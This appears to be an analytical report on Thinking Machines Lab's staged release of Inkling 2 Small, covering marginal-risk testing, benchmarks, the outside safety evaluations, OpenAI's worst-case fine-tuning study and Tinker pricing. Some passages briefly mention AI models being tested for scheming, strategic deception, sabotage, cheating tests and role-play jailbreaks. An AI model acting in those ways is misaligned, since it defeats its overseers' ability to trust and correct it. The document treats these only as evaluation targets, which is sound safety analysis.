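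The target week is the hardest detail to reconcile with the framework. A delay for testing is useful only if a bad result could change the decision, and the company did not yet have the results when it named the week. It had also left itself few ways to fix a problem in that time. It could have trained the model to refuse more, but people who downloaded the weights could have removed the refusals in minutes. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data would have required retraining the model from scratch. In practice, if testing had found a serious problem, the company could only have delayed the release further or kept the model closed.

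The announcement made both of those more awkward. Developers were already planning around the promised weights, and Artificial Analysis had reported that their release would make Inkling 2 Small the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. The company can say that it had only stated an intention to release them, conditional on testing. But because the weights came out on schedule, nobody outside the company knows how bad the test results would have had to be to stop the release.

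A second possible reply is that the company was monitoring access throughout. Hosting the model made this possible, but the strength of the reply depends on how many training runs the company examined, what it looked for and whether anything it saw could have delayed the release of the weights.

The most persuasive defence is that the model was not at the frontier. Artificial Analysis placed it level with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models. An open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 32.6 on the same index, against 30.6 for Inkling 2 Small, in the company's own comparison, which Park reproduced. Someone looking for a capable model to misuse could already download DeepSeek's, and its Chinese origin would hardly deter them. General scores are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, but judging by them, neither early fine-tuning nor open weights would add much risk.

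But this defence also weakens the case for releasing the model in stages. If comparable models are already in circulation, defenders gain little from a week's notice of one more, and there is little need to ask whether the world is ready for it. The company still had a narrower reason to wait. Inkling 2 Small was much stronger than its predecessors, so the company could not simply rely on its July conclusion about them, and it wanted outside testers to finish before it released the weights, which it could not undo. That reason is sensible and doesn't depend on most of the July framework.

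The company's next release suggests that it does not treat this order as a fixed rule. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that the much smaller Mini came out with open weights and on Tinker on the same day, 20 November. This is consistent with the company choosing the most open option for each model. To judge whether it chose well, an outsider would need to know what evidence the company requires.

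### The stop conditions are still missing

The company acknowledged this gap in July. It called the essay "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard" and listed the questions it had yet to settle: what evidence justifies a move to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes in a model should halt the process, and how to measure whether the world is ready. It said it planned to publish a more detailed framework with evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions.

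A stop condition is a result that a developer has agreed in advance will keep it from going further. For example, a company might commit to keeping a model's weights closed if a version of the model trained never to refuse gave beginners substantially more help with a biological weapon than the best model already available for download. Outsiders could then compare the test result with the commitment.

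Thinking Machines does not appear to have published the detailed framework by early December 2026. It had set no deadline and said it would write the document as it learned from Inkling and later models. In August it kept another promise from the same essay when it began offering researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits for work on the safety of open-weight models (Thinking Machines Lab, *Announcing Safety Research Grants*).

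The call for proposals helps explain why stop conditions are difficult to write. It lists several problems for researchers to work on, including how to estimate the worst a model can do after release, how quickly safeguards fail as an attacker uses more time, data or computing power, and how to measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models. The biological example above depends on all three. A company could still commit to a rough threshold and revise it as the measurements improve. The UK AI Security Institute has drafted a checklist of questions for developers to answer when they publish weights.

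## What was known about the model's risks when its weights were published?

When Thinking Machines published Inkling 2 Small's weights around 12 November, outsiders could compare the model's general ability with that of other open-weight models in some detail. They had much less information about whether it had abilities that would make it dangerous. The company's fullest explanation of how it judges that danger dated from July and concerned its earlier models.

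### The marginal-risk test

In its July essay on open weights, Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small mainly by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that of existing models. It used this test because neither model was among the most capable in the world.

The test starts from what a malicious person could do anyway. Suppose someone wants help breaking into unpatched servers and can already download a model that gives a good deal of it. If a new model gives the same amount of help, publishing it changes little, even though the help itself is harmful. In other words,

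marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are published − expected harm if they are not

Both terms include the harm people do with existing models, so a model can be quite dangerous and still have a marginal risk near zero. To apply the test, a developer has to know how well its own model and the best public alternatives perform harmful tasks.

A model can also add risk without being more capable than its rivals. If it matched them on a tenth of the hardware, for example, many more people could use it. The company wrote that staying behind the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient" for a safe release. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, the ease of customising it or its accessibility would make a harmful ability easier to use.

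### Inkling 2 Small beside models that were already public

In the November launch post, Thinking Machines Lab compared the new model with several open-weight models of similar standing. These are its coding results beside those of three Chinese models.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4% | 28.5% | 17.3% | 14.2% |
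| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.1% | 77.0% | 68.5% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro 2 (hard) | 86.3% | – | 88.2% | – |
| Vibe Code Bench 1.1 | 81.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 30.8% |
| PostTrainBench 1.2 | 31.9% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Terminal Bench Science 0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 4.8% |

In every row, at least one of the other models beat Inkling 2 Small. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 also beat it on a test that gave models ten hours to speed up small programs for GPUs. Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 of the 69 tasks over four attempts, compared with 55.25 for DeepSeek and 55.75 for Kimi. Developers usually pick comparisons that flatter their own model, so a table in which Inkling 2 Small never comes first is fairly good evidence that equally strong coding models were already available.

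Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, just behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This is further evidence that, judged by general ability alone, the release added little to what anyone could already download.

Inkling 2 Small, however, scored 18 points higher on the index than the company's earlier Inkling-Small, with especially large gains on agentic tasks, in which a model plans and carries out many steps by itself. The score rose from 5% to 46% on AutomationBench-AA, one of these tests, and from 5% to 25% on FrontierCode. These gains matter for misuse because breaking into a computer system also takes many steps, and a model that goes wrong after ten of them is of limited use to an attacker.

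So the model was much more capable than its predecessor but no more capable than its rivals, and the marginal-risk test depends only on the comparison with rivals. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that in July, Inkling-Small and DeepSeek V4 Flash both scored 40 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. (The index has since been made harder, so the 40 can't be compared with November's 31.) Within about three months, each company had released a stronger model, and the new models' scores were again nearly equal. Based on general scores, the test result would have been reassuring both times, although the models had improved a great deal in between.

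The most serious weakness of marginal risk as a standard for release is that small increases add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises expected harm by 5%, and each judges that increase too small to matter, expected harm rises by about 63% in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every release met the standard. Each release also raises the baseline against which the next is judged. Since 12 November, other developers have been able to cite Inkling 2 Small as already available.

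The test may permit dangerous models, but if one is already public, a developer that withholds an equivalent model prevents very little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits. This is a strong argument for any single release, but it fails as a policy for the whole industry. If the industry had a fixed limit as well as a relative one, it could decide to stop at some level of danger.

### Why general scores are weak evidence

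Dangerous abilities may not rise in step with general ability, although many researchers assume they do. Thinking Machines argued in its July essay that part of the danger depends on specific knowledge. In biology, much of what a malicious person would need is protocols, conditions and experimental results, which a model learns from particular documents in its training data and can't easily work out by reasoning. Two models with equal general scores could therefore differ greatly in how much they know about making a weapon, depending on what their developers left in the data.

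The company cites early experiments in which filtering such documents out of the training data lowered scores on harmful tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. But it also warns that a model that reasons well might work out some of the missing knowledge, and that the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too blurred for a filter. Whether or not filtering works, nobody can tell from Inkling 2 Small's place on a coding table whether it knows more or less about biology than DeepSeek's model.

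Even within coding, a model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Small beat Claude Sonnet 5.5, run at medium effort, by 25% to 11% on FrontierCode, but lost to it by 30% to 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Park, who went through the model card, found that Inkling 2 Small also scored below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on Terminal-Bench. Attackers do much of their work at the command line, so this low score is mildly reassuring, but the test covers ordinary tasks.

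The November improvement also looks larger on some tests than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test, Inkling-Small scored 80.2% and Inkling 2 Small scored 82.2%. Anyone who looked only at that test would have thought the two models nearly equal and might have relied on the July safety results for both.

General scores are an even weaker guide to how a model responds to harmful requests. The July model card includes results from FORTRESS, which mixes requests that conceal a dangerous aim with harmless requests that resemble them. Inkling-Small handled 71.6% of the dangerous requests safely, compared with 32.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had the same overall index score.

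The general comparison is more reliable for some dangers than for others. Finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it, so the coding results are real but indirect evidence that Inkling 2 Small added little to the risk of computer attacks. They are almost useless for judging the risk of biological or chemical weapons, where only direct tests would help.

### How the company tested its July models

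Thinking Machines did test Inkling and Inkling-Small directly, in three ways.

Thinking Machines' own staff tested what both models knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks, and whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also ran tests for general misuse, which included direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models could use tools. A third set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that resembled them, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reported that both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

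Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling, each with its own area:

- **Scale AI**, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, looked for ways to make the model break the company's rules of behaviour.
- **Handshake AI**, an arm of the careers platform Handshake, tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
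- **FAR.AI**, a research organisation for AI safety, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in CBRN and computer security.
- **Apollo Research**, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, tested for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise when a test is under way.

According to the company, the testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Where safeguards were the relevant measure, the testers did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of comparable models.

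The company also trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran its CBRN and computer-security tests on them. These tests matter more for open weights than any test of refusals, because people who have the weights can remove the refusals. Refusals can also lower a model's score on a dangerous task that it is able to do. The company wrote that the compliant variants gave no new help with CBRN or computer attacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

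The company judged from these results that publishing Inkling's weights would probably add no "material risk" to what open-weight models already made possible. The testing was well designed because it covered abilities as well as refusals, involved people from outside the company, and measured the models with their safeguards removed.

But outsiders can check very little of it. Neither the essay nor the Inkling-Small card gives a score for any CBRN or computer-security test, before or after refusals were removed. The essay summarises the outside testers' findings in a single sentence and doesn't include their reports. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* describes the same range of tests for the larger model. The day after its release, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the card was "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs".

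The only safety figures on the Inkling-Small card concern refusals. The model refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test, scoring 98.4%, but every model on the card scored above 97%, so the test hardly distinguishes them. Scores varied much more on the dangerous requests in FORTRESS, where open-weight models from other developers ranged from 32.0% to 86.3%. A model could score almost anywhere in that range and count as in line with the others, so a developer that compares its model with "existing open-weight models" should specify which ones.

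Thinking Machines reported in the card that Inkling-Small still sometimes complied when a user presented a harmful topic as role-play or raised it indirectly. The company considered this normal for an open-weight model and advised businesses not to rely on refusals alone, but to add a separate filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that checks the model's inputs and outputs. A business with a public chatbot has good reason to follow that advice, but someone who downloads the model to do harm will ignore it.

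The card gives a firmer result on loss of control, meaning the risk that a model itself acts against the people in charge of it. The company tested Inkling-Small's skill at long tasks, strategic deception and sabotage, and found it "materially below frontier capabilities". Because this finding rests on the model's limited ability, the November improvement casts more doubt on it than on the card's other findings. The score on a test of long automated tasks rose from 5% to 46%, so the model needs a new assessment.

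### What came out about Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines published a model card for Inkling 2 Small at launch, and the launch post covers safety, alignment and limitations. The post lists the lack of audio input as a limitation, which removes one of the three routes the July testers used to send harmful prompts. The July results for images don't apply to this model either, because it takes in images through a new component.

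The outside tests were still unfinished at launch, so none of these launch-day documents could report their final results. In its statement about the weights, Thinking Machines did not name the testers or describe what they would examine, so they may or may not have been the July testers. As of early December 2026, neither the company nor the testers seems to have published findings from the completed tests.

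The main public sign that the tests went acceptably is therefore the release itself. It is some evidence, because the company had reason to fear the embarrassment of publishing a model that testers had warned against. But it shows only that the company considered the results good enough.

On 6 November, while the model's weights were still closed, Connor Frank of the testing firm Vals AI published *Inkling 2 Small: An Inkling of Profanity*, which counted swear words in the reasoning that the model wrote to itself in 2,655 runs across 13 benchmarks. The most common swear word appeared in 50 of the runs, or about 2%, usually late in a long run that went on to fail. The model wrote it 316 times in total, including 241 times in just two runaway runs.

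Hosted access was enough for an outside firm to read the model's reasoning on a large scale and catch behaviour that most users would never see. The firm was not running a safety test, and swearing is harmless, but a safety researcher could have searched the same kind of record for signs of deception or attempts to cheat a test. Hosted access would not have let that researcher measure how harmful a model an attacker could make from the published weights.

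### What a week of testing can add

The testers probably had longer than the week between launch and release. The company referred to the "completion" of the tests, which suggests that they had already begun, and in July the outside organisations had started testing before the launch. Still, a deadline of about a week limits what anyone can do with a finished model.

In a week, testers can run automated tests of dangerous knowledge, which take hours or days, and repeat them on a variant that doesn't refuse. Dozens of people can try to make the model misbehave, and the company can compare the results with those of DeepSeek's model under the same conditions. If Inkling 2 Small had been far better than its rivals at planning a computer attack, testers would very likely have discovered this within the week.

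Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest rate reasonably consistent with *n* clean runs. After 2,655 clean runs, the number that Frank read, the true rate could still be about 0.11%, or some 1,100 incidents per million runs. A popular model can reach a million runs quickly. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Attackers look for unusual inputs that testers missed, so the rate for a determined user could be much higher.

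Some questions about a model's risks take more than a week to answer, whatever the budget. To find out whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit people, give half of them access to the model and compare how the two groups perform over weeks or months. Testers also get better at drawing out a model's abilities as they learn which tools and instructions suit it, and people who download the weights have unlimited time to learn this.

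A short test gives stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If the model completes a dangerous task, the result is nearly conclusive, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. To make a failure more convincing as evidence of safety, testers have to try harder to make the model dangerous than a real attacker is likely to.

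### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025, it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, then measured how dangerous it had become. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For computer security, they trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the resulting models with open and closed models on OpenAI's tests for severe risks.

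The trained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards, in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

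In the July tests of Inkling, Thinking Machines trained variants to stop refusing, which shows what a model can already do. OpenAI trained gpt-oss both to stop refusing and to get better at the dangerous tasks. Training only for compliance gives a lower estimate of the worst case, because a model that has never practised a task may perform far below what it could learn, and an attacker with money and skill could train it further.

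The OpenAI study also had a fixed limit. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its "High" level as well as with other open models, so it could have found gpt-oss too dangerous even if the other models were equally dangerous. This guards against the moving baseline, provided OpenAI doesn't change that level.

The study found a possible small increase in biological risk, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Marginal risk is rarely zero, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026), who published the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, described the net new harm from the release as "limited". Thinking Machines used "material" in much the same way in July, and neither group defined its term with a number.

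The method has its own limits. OpenAI tested its own model and covered only two areas. Its result reflects what its researchers achieved with 2025 techniques, and someone with better techniques might get more capability out of the same weights. The result also doesn't show that Inkling 2 Small is safe, since that is a much later model trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks.

Thinking Machines knew of the study, which it cited in its July essay as an example of how fine-tuning reveals the true upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. It also had the equipment for a similar test, since it sells reinforcement-learning runs to customers. All of Inkling 2 Small's reinforcement learning took nine days, and training for one or two dangerous skills would need far fewer attempts. The company could have run such a test before 12 November if it had the tasks ready when the main training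 ended.

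## How does releasing on Tinker first serve the company's fine-tuning business?

Thinking Machines gives away the weights of Inkling 2 Small and charges people to train and run the model. Until it released the weights, no other company could sell either service. Others can now compete, but the model is so large that most users will still pay someone to host it, and launching on Tinker first gave Thinking Machines a week to attract those customers before competitors could.

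### How a free model earns money

The Apache 2.0 license lets other hosts sell access to the model without paying Thinking Machines, so the company has to earn money from services. Tinker charges by the token, with separate rates for input (text given to the model), sampling (text it generates) and training, and charges extra for storing checkpoints.

Sacra's investor research, *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*, describes the open releases as the "top of funnel". Developers try the free weights, then move to paid training and hosting when they need reliable computing power or a model fitted to their own data. Sacra thinks this works only if the company builds up the paid services before open weights become a commodity. In July, the software developer Simon Willison similarly saw the first Inkling as a base model for customers to fine-tune on Tinker.

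In mid-November, Thinking Machines Lab listed these prices on Tinker, in dollars per million tokens. The training prices are for sequences of up to 256,000 tokens.

| Base model | Active parameters | Input | Sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 17 billion | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Inkling-Small | 12 billion | 0.58 | 1.44 | 3.47 |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 1.87 | 4.68 | 11.23 |
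| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 0.60 | 3.60 | 4.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 0.84 | 2.11 | 5.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 1.65 | 7.50 | 12.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 |

Training Inkling 2 Small costs half as much, $1.50, if no sequence is longer than 64,000 tokens. The prices for input and sampling are the same at either length. Input that the service has recently processed and kept in a cache costs $0.03.

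The company says it prices mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters. The Qwen model in the table has as many active parameters as Inkling 2 Small but costs four times as much to train and 7.5 times as much to sample from, so other factors must also affect the price. Thinking Machines may run its own model more efficiently, since it designed the model and trained it in a four-bit format. It may also accept a lower margin to steer customers towards its own model. The price list alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but either way Tinker customers have a strong financial reason to choose Inkling 2 Small.

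### What a training job costs

Supervised training is very cheap at these prices. If each of the insurer's ten thousand old claims is 2,000 tokens long and each decision 200, one pass over all of them takes 22 million tokens and costs $33.

Reinforcement learning costs much more because the model has to write its own training material. The customer pays for each token twice, once when the model writes it and again when Tinker trains on it. Suppose the insurer's program samples eight attempts at each of the ten thousand claims, and each attempt, including the model's reasoning, averages 25,000 tokens. That makes 2 billion tokens:

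- sampling: 2,000 million × $1.00 = $2,000
- training at 64K: 2,000 million × $1.50 = $3,000

Input adds little to the cost. The model reads 160 million tokens of claims, which cost $48 at the full rate, or about $10 if the seven repeats of each claim are read from the cache. The program also sends each claim back with the attempt, which adds $240 if Tinker charges the training rate for those tokens too. The whole run costs a little over $5,000. With sequences longer than 64,000 tokens, sampling and training on the same 2 billion tokens would cost $8,000, compared with about $17,000 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

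Input becomes expensive when a model works as an agent, because the model rereads the whole history of the job at every step. If a job has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, half of them written by the model, the model writes 25,000 tokens in total, for $0.025, but reads about 1.2 million. Reading them would cost $0.37 at the full input rate, but costs about $0.05 when the cache works well.

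A customer who upgrades from Inkling-Small to Inkling 2 Small may pay almost six times as much for the same list of jobs, even though the price per token has fallen. On Artificial Analysis's index, the older model cost $0.20 per task and the new one cost $1.18. The new model wrote about 150,000 tokens per task, which cost only $0.15 at Tinker's price, so nearly all the rest of the cost must be input. Inkling 2 Small is still cheap for its ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a similar score, cost $7.77 per task, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort cost $10.02.

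The cost also depends on the language of the text. Park found that the new tokeniser cuts Korean text into about 31% more tokens, and multiplied the counts by Tinker's prices. Sampling during training was still cheaper than with Inkling-Small, but training itself was more expensive, at about $1.97 ($1.50 × 1.31) against $1.73 for the older model.

These sums suggest that Thinking Machines earns almost nothing from a firm that fine-tunes once on old records, and that it needs customers who run reinforcement learning repeatedly or use the finished model heavily.

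### A week as the only seller

Thinking Machines didn't use its lack of competitors during the closed week to charge more. Artificial Analysis recorded prices of $0.30 for input and $1.00 for sampling on launch day, and TrustList recorded the same training prices that the company listed after the weights came out. TrustList took the separate training rate as a sign that the release was aimed at people who fine-tune. That is likely true, but the rate is poor evidence for it because Tinker has a separate training rate for every model it offers for training.

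The company was also poorly placed to sell inference at scale. Its service for running models without training them was still in beta in mid-November, and customers who wanted to use it in production had to join a waiting list and state their expected volume. A small product could send its requests to Tinker that week, but a large one might not have got enough capacity.

Thinking Machines would have needed 200 runs like the insurer's $5,000 one to bring in $1 million during the week. It may have sold more or less than that. But $1 million is 0.05% of its $2 billion seed round, so the week's direct revenue was probably not a major consideration.

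The customers Tinker gains during the week could be worth more than the week's sales. A team that starts on Tinker writes its training program around the service's functions, builds its tests there and learns which settings work. It could later download its adapter and run it elsewhere, but it would have to rewrite part of the program to continue training with another provider. A week is long enough to start such a project, but hardly long enough to make a team dependent on the service. The company also got publicity twice, once for the launch and once for the weights.

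### Why people still pay for a model they can download

The memory needed to hold a model is roughly its number of parameters times the size of each one. For 594 billion parameters, that is about 300 gigabytes at four bits (half a byte) each, or about 1.2 terabytes at 16 bits. The official four-bit files are larger, at 393 gigabytes, probably because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing.

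At about 32 tokens a second, the fastest home machine on RigBase takes almost nine hours to generate a million tokens, for which Tinker charges $1. If the machine ran nonstop for a year, its output would cost about $1,000 on Tinker, not counting the text it processes as input. A computer with as much memory costs thousands of dollars. Running the model at home is therefore unlikely to save money, though people have other good reasons to do it, such as privacy or curiosity.

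Renting a larger machine pays off only with heavy use. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints*, a catalogue of models that customers can run on rented hardware, lists the first Inkling on eight Nvidia H200 processors for $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month. On Tinker, $40 buys 40 million sampled tokens of Inkling 2 Small. The rented machine would have to generate more than 11,000 tokens a second to match that price, enough for about 370 simultaneous conversations at 30 tokens a second each. Inkling 2 Small is smaller than Inkling and might fit on half the machine, which would halve the required rate. Counting input tokens would lower it further. But a business whose staff use the model only during office hours would still struggle to reach that rate.

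A provider that serves many customers can charge low prices because it can keep its machines busy. The same applies to training, where several customers' adapters can share one copy of the base model. Beam, which sells GPU computing, judges Tinker cheap for short bursts of experiments and for large mixture-of-experts models. For small models that customers could run themselves, it puts Tinker at about two to four times the price of raw GPU time. Beam has an interest in steering customers away from Tinker, so its praise for Tinker on large models is more convincing than its criticism on small ones.

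### Competition from other hosts

Although the model's size protects the hosting business, Tinker still has to compete with other hosts, five of which were already offering Inkling 2 Small by 13 November. The company's July models had been open for longer, and their prices show the effect this kind of competition can have.

Artificial Analysis' *Inkling (Xhigh) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists the first Inkling at a blended price of $0.71 per million tokens at DeepInfra and $0.72 at both Together AI and Thinking Machines. The blend assumes 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. With prices this close, customers may choose by speed. Thinking Machines took nearly 11 minutes per task, compared with just over seven at Modal, the fastest host.

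Thinking Machines did better with Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.20 on the company's own service and $0.29 at DeepInfra, which was also slower. Thinking Machines charged $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output to run the model, while OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts, listed it at $0.45 for input and $1.20 for output.

By the same blended measure, Inkling 2 Small cost $0.18 on the company's service, the lowest of its three models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*. That price leaves other hosts little room to undercut it, but the company can't expect much profit from running the model unless its own costs are very low. Training is a more promising source of profit because a rival needs more than a copy of the model to compete. It also has to let customers write their own training loops and manage the hardware for them.

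### Depending on the provider

Open weights let customers use the model elsewhere if Thinking Machines raised its prices or dropped the model, and both are realistic possibilities. Beam reported that the price of training Qwen3-8B on Tinker would rise from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens on 17 July 2026, and the company's current price list includes the increase. Thinking Machines also retired Kimi K2.5 from Tinker on 12 July and later scheduled three more models for retirement on 23 October.

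During the closed week, customers could not take the model elsewhere. Someone who built a product on it on 6 November was relying on the company's stated intention to release the weights. The risk was modest because the wait was short and the company had released the weights of both its earlier models. A cautious firm could also have experimented for a week before using the model for anything important.

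Leaving Tinker is harder than it looks, because most customers who leave will need another host. Doubleword, which had offered the first Inkling, shut it down on 30 October, less than four months after the model came out, and recommended an Nvidia model instead. Customers who have downloaded the weights can keep them, but if every host drops a model this size, each customer will have to pay the full cost of the hardware to run it.

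### Signs of demand

Thinking Machines does not seem to have published revenue figures for Tinker, so outsiders have to judge the business from indirect evidence.

The company's 2025 seed round was reported to value it at $12 billion, but SiliconANGLE later gave $10 billion, most likely because only the higher figure includes the $2 billion raised. With $2 billion in new capital, the company can afford to sell at a loss for some time, so low prices on Tinker don't prove that its costs are low.

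Thinking Machines has also used discounts to attract customers. Forkast reported that fine-tuning on Inkling-Small was half price at its July launch, which would have cut the 64K training rate from $1.73 to about $0.87. In mid-November, the price list discounted only Nvidia's Nemotron models, also by 50%. Inkling 2 Small had no discount, although its full training price was already below Inkling-Small's.

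The best usage numbers come from outside Tinker and are not encouraging. On 24 October, OpenRouter's *Thinkingmachines* showed 510 billion tokens for the free versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small and 31.5 billion for the paid ones, so about 94% of the tokens were free. Even if every paid token had been output, the most expensive kind, customers would have spent less than $70,000 at the listed prices, and that money would have gone to the hosts. OpenRouter is only one marketplace and doesn't count fine-tuning or direct use of Tinker. The figures also predate the much stronger Inkling 2 Small. Still, they suggest that free access to the July models led to far more use than paid demand did, which is the problem Sacra warned about.

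Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, reportedly used Inkling-Small for its SWE-2 Flash model. If so, a serious developer found the model good enough to build on. But this doesn't by itself show that Tinker is earning money, because Inkling-Small's weights are public and Cognition could have trained its version on any suitable machines without paying Thinking Machines.

The company's safety grants also bring people to the service, because researchers receive them as Tinker credits. At current prices, a full grant of $50,000 would pay for about ten runs the size of the insurer's. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and researchers who use them learn Tinker. The grants can still produce useful safety research, much as free software for universities can help students while training future customers.

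### Was the week about sales or safety?

Thinking Machines offered Inkling 2 Small, a strong new model, only on its own service before releasing the weights. This is roughly what one would expect whether the company wanted to protect its sales or was waiting for safety tests. To protect sales, a company would hold weights back when exclusivity was most valuable, and for long enough to win customers. If it was waiting for safety tests, it would hold them back until the tests ended.

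One way to measure how much this should change anyone's mind is to compare how likely the week was under each account:

odds after = odds before × P(one-week gap | sales) / P(one-week gap | safety)

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a sales-minded company would choose such a gap 30% of the time and a safety-minded one 40% of the time. Someone who began with even odds would then favor the safety account only slightly, 57% to 43%.

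The one-week gap fits slightly awkwardly with the idea that Thinking Machines released the model on Tinker first to sell fine-tuning. A month or a quarter would have been better for capturing customers, who need time to choose a model, prepare data, train and put the result to use. The company also told customers from the start that the exclusivity would soon end, and it planned to bring the model to other platforms. However, a week was short for testing as well as for sales.

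The first Inkling is also evidence against the sales explanation for the delay. The company gave up exclusivity on that model, its largest, by releasing the weights on the first day. Outside testers had examined it before launch, which fits the safety explanation well. However, exclusivity on Inkling may have been worth less. It scored 12 on Artificial Analysis's current index, against 31 for Inkling 2 Small, and a new company may have needed attention more than a week of exclusivity. On Sacra's view of the business, holding weights back delays the company's own advertising.

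The same-day release of Inkling 2 Mini is consistent with either a business or a safety reason for holding back Small's weights for a week. People can run a model as small as Mini on their own machines, so there was less hosting business to protect, and the company may have seen less danger in publishing it.

The sales account explains somewhat better than the safety account why Tinker was the only host. For safety, someone had to control the weights and monitor their use, but a few trusted hosts could have done that under contract. Whatever its motives, though, the company had a practical reason to use only its own service, since each extra copy would have raised the risk of theft and arranging contracts for a single week may not have been worth the trouble.

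The two motives may also explain different parts of the decision. The outside testing explains why the weights came out only on about 12 November, but not why the company launched the model on the 5th. It could have waited a week and released everything together, as it had done with the first Inkling. The commercial motive explains the early launch more naturally, because launching early gave the company a week of sales and customer feedback while the testers finished. On this reading, the company could help Tinker by launching there early, without delaying the weights.

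## Was Inkling 2 Small an open-weight model during that week, and is it one now?

Inkling 2 Small became an open-weight model around 12 November, when Thinking Machines published its weights, and has been one since. It was not one during the week beginning 5 November, because the public could not yet download the weights.

Özcan and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, under which people must also be free to modify and fine-tune the weights. Tinker customers could fine-tune the model from the first day, but this arguably didn't meet that requirement, because they were training adapters on the company's machines and the company kept control of the model. Under the January 2026 version of its service terms, Thinking Machines Lab does not let customers download the weights of its own models unless it expressly agrees in writing. It keeps ownership of the base model, makes no claim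 to the changes a customer adds, and may remove any model at any time.

Thinking Machines described the weights as "closed" in its launch post, so the model's status was not really in dispute. The confusion came from people who treated the promised release as if it had already happened.

### A rank based on a promise

On launch day, Artificial Analysis listed Inkling 2 Small as a proprietary model, with a planned Apache 2.0 release and the date "unconfirmed". But its article led with the claim that the company's plan "would make it the highest-scoring open weights model developed outside China". The page's shorter title called the model "the highest scoring open weights model outside of China pending weights release".

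The longer wording is accurate because it is conditional. The shorter one puts a model in first place before it qualified, and a hurried reader could easily miss the last three words.

Someone who looks up the best open-weight model usually wants to download it, and on 5 November the weights weren't available. Their release also depended on safety tests that were still under way. If the tests had gone badly, Thinking Machines could have kept the weights closed after receiving the publicity for opening them. If testing firms routinely ranked models as open-weight before their weights were released, developers could gain a reputation for openness through announcements alone.

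The score was also for the version running on Tinker. The weights released later could have performed differently if the company changed the model after the safety tests or published a more heavily compressed version. There is no sign that it did either, but nobody outside the company could have ruled that out on 5 November.

Still, a team choosing a model that week had good reason to care that a strong one would soon be available to download. Thinking Machines' record made its promise to release the weights credible, and it kept that promise. Artificial Analysis also stated the model's actual status clearly in the body of its article. But it could have served the same readers by ranking the model as proprietary, mentioning the planned release, and moving the model to the open-weight list when the files appeared.

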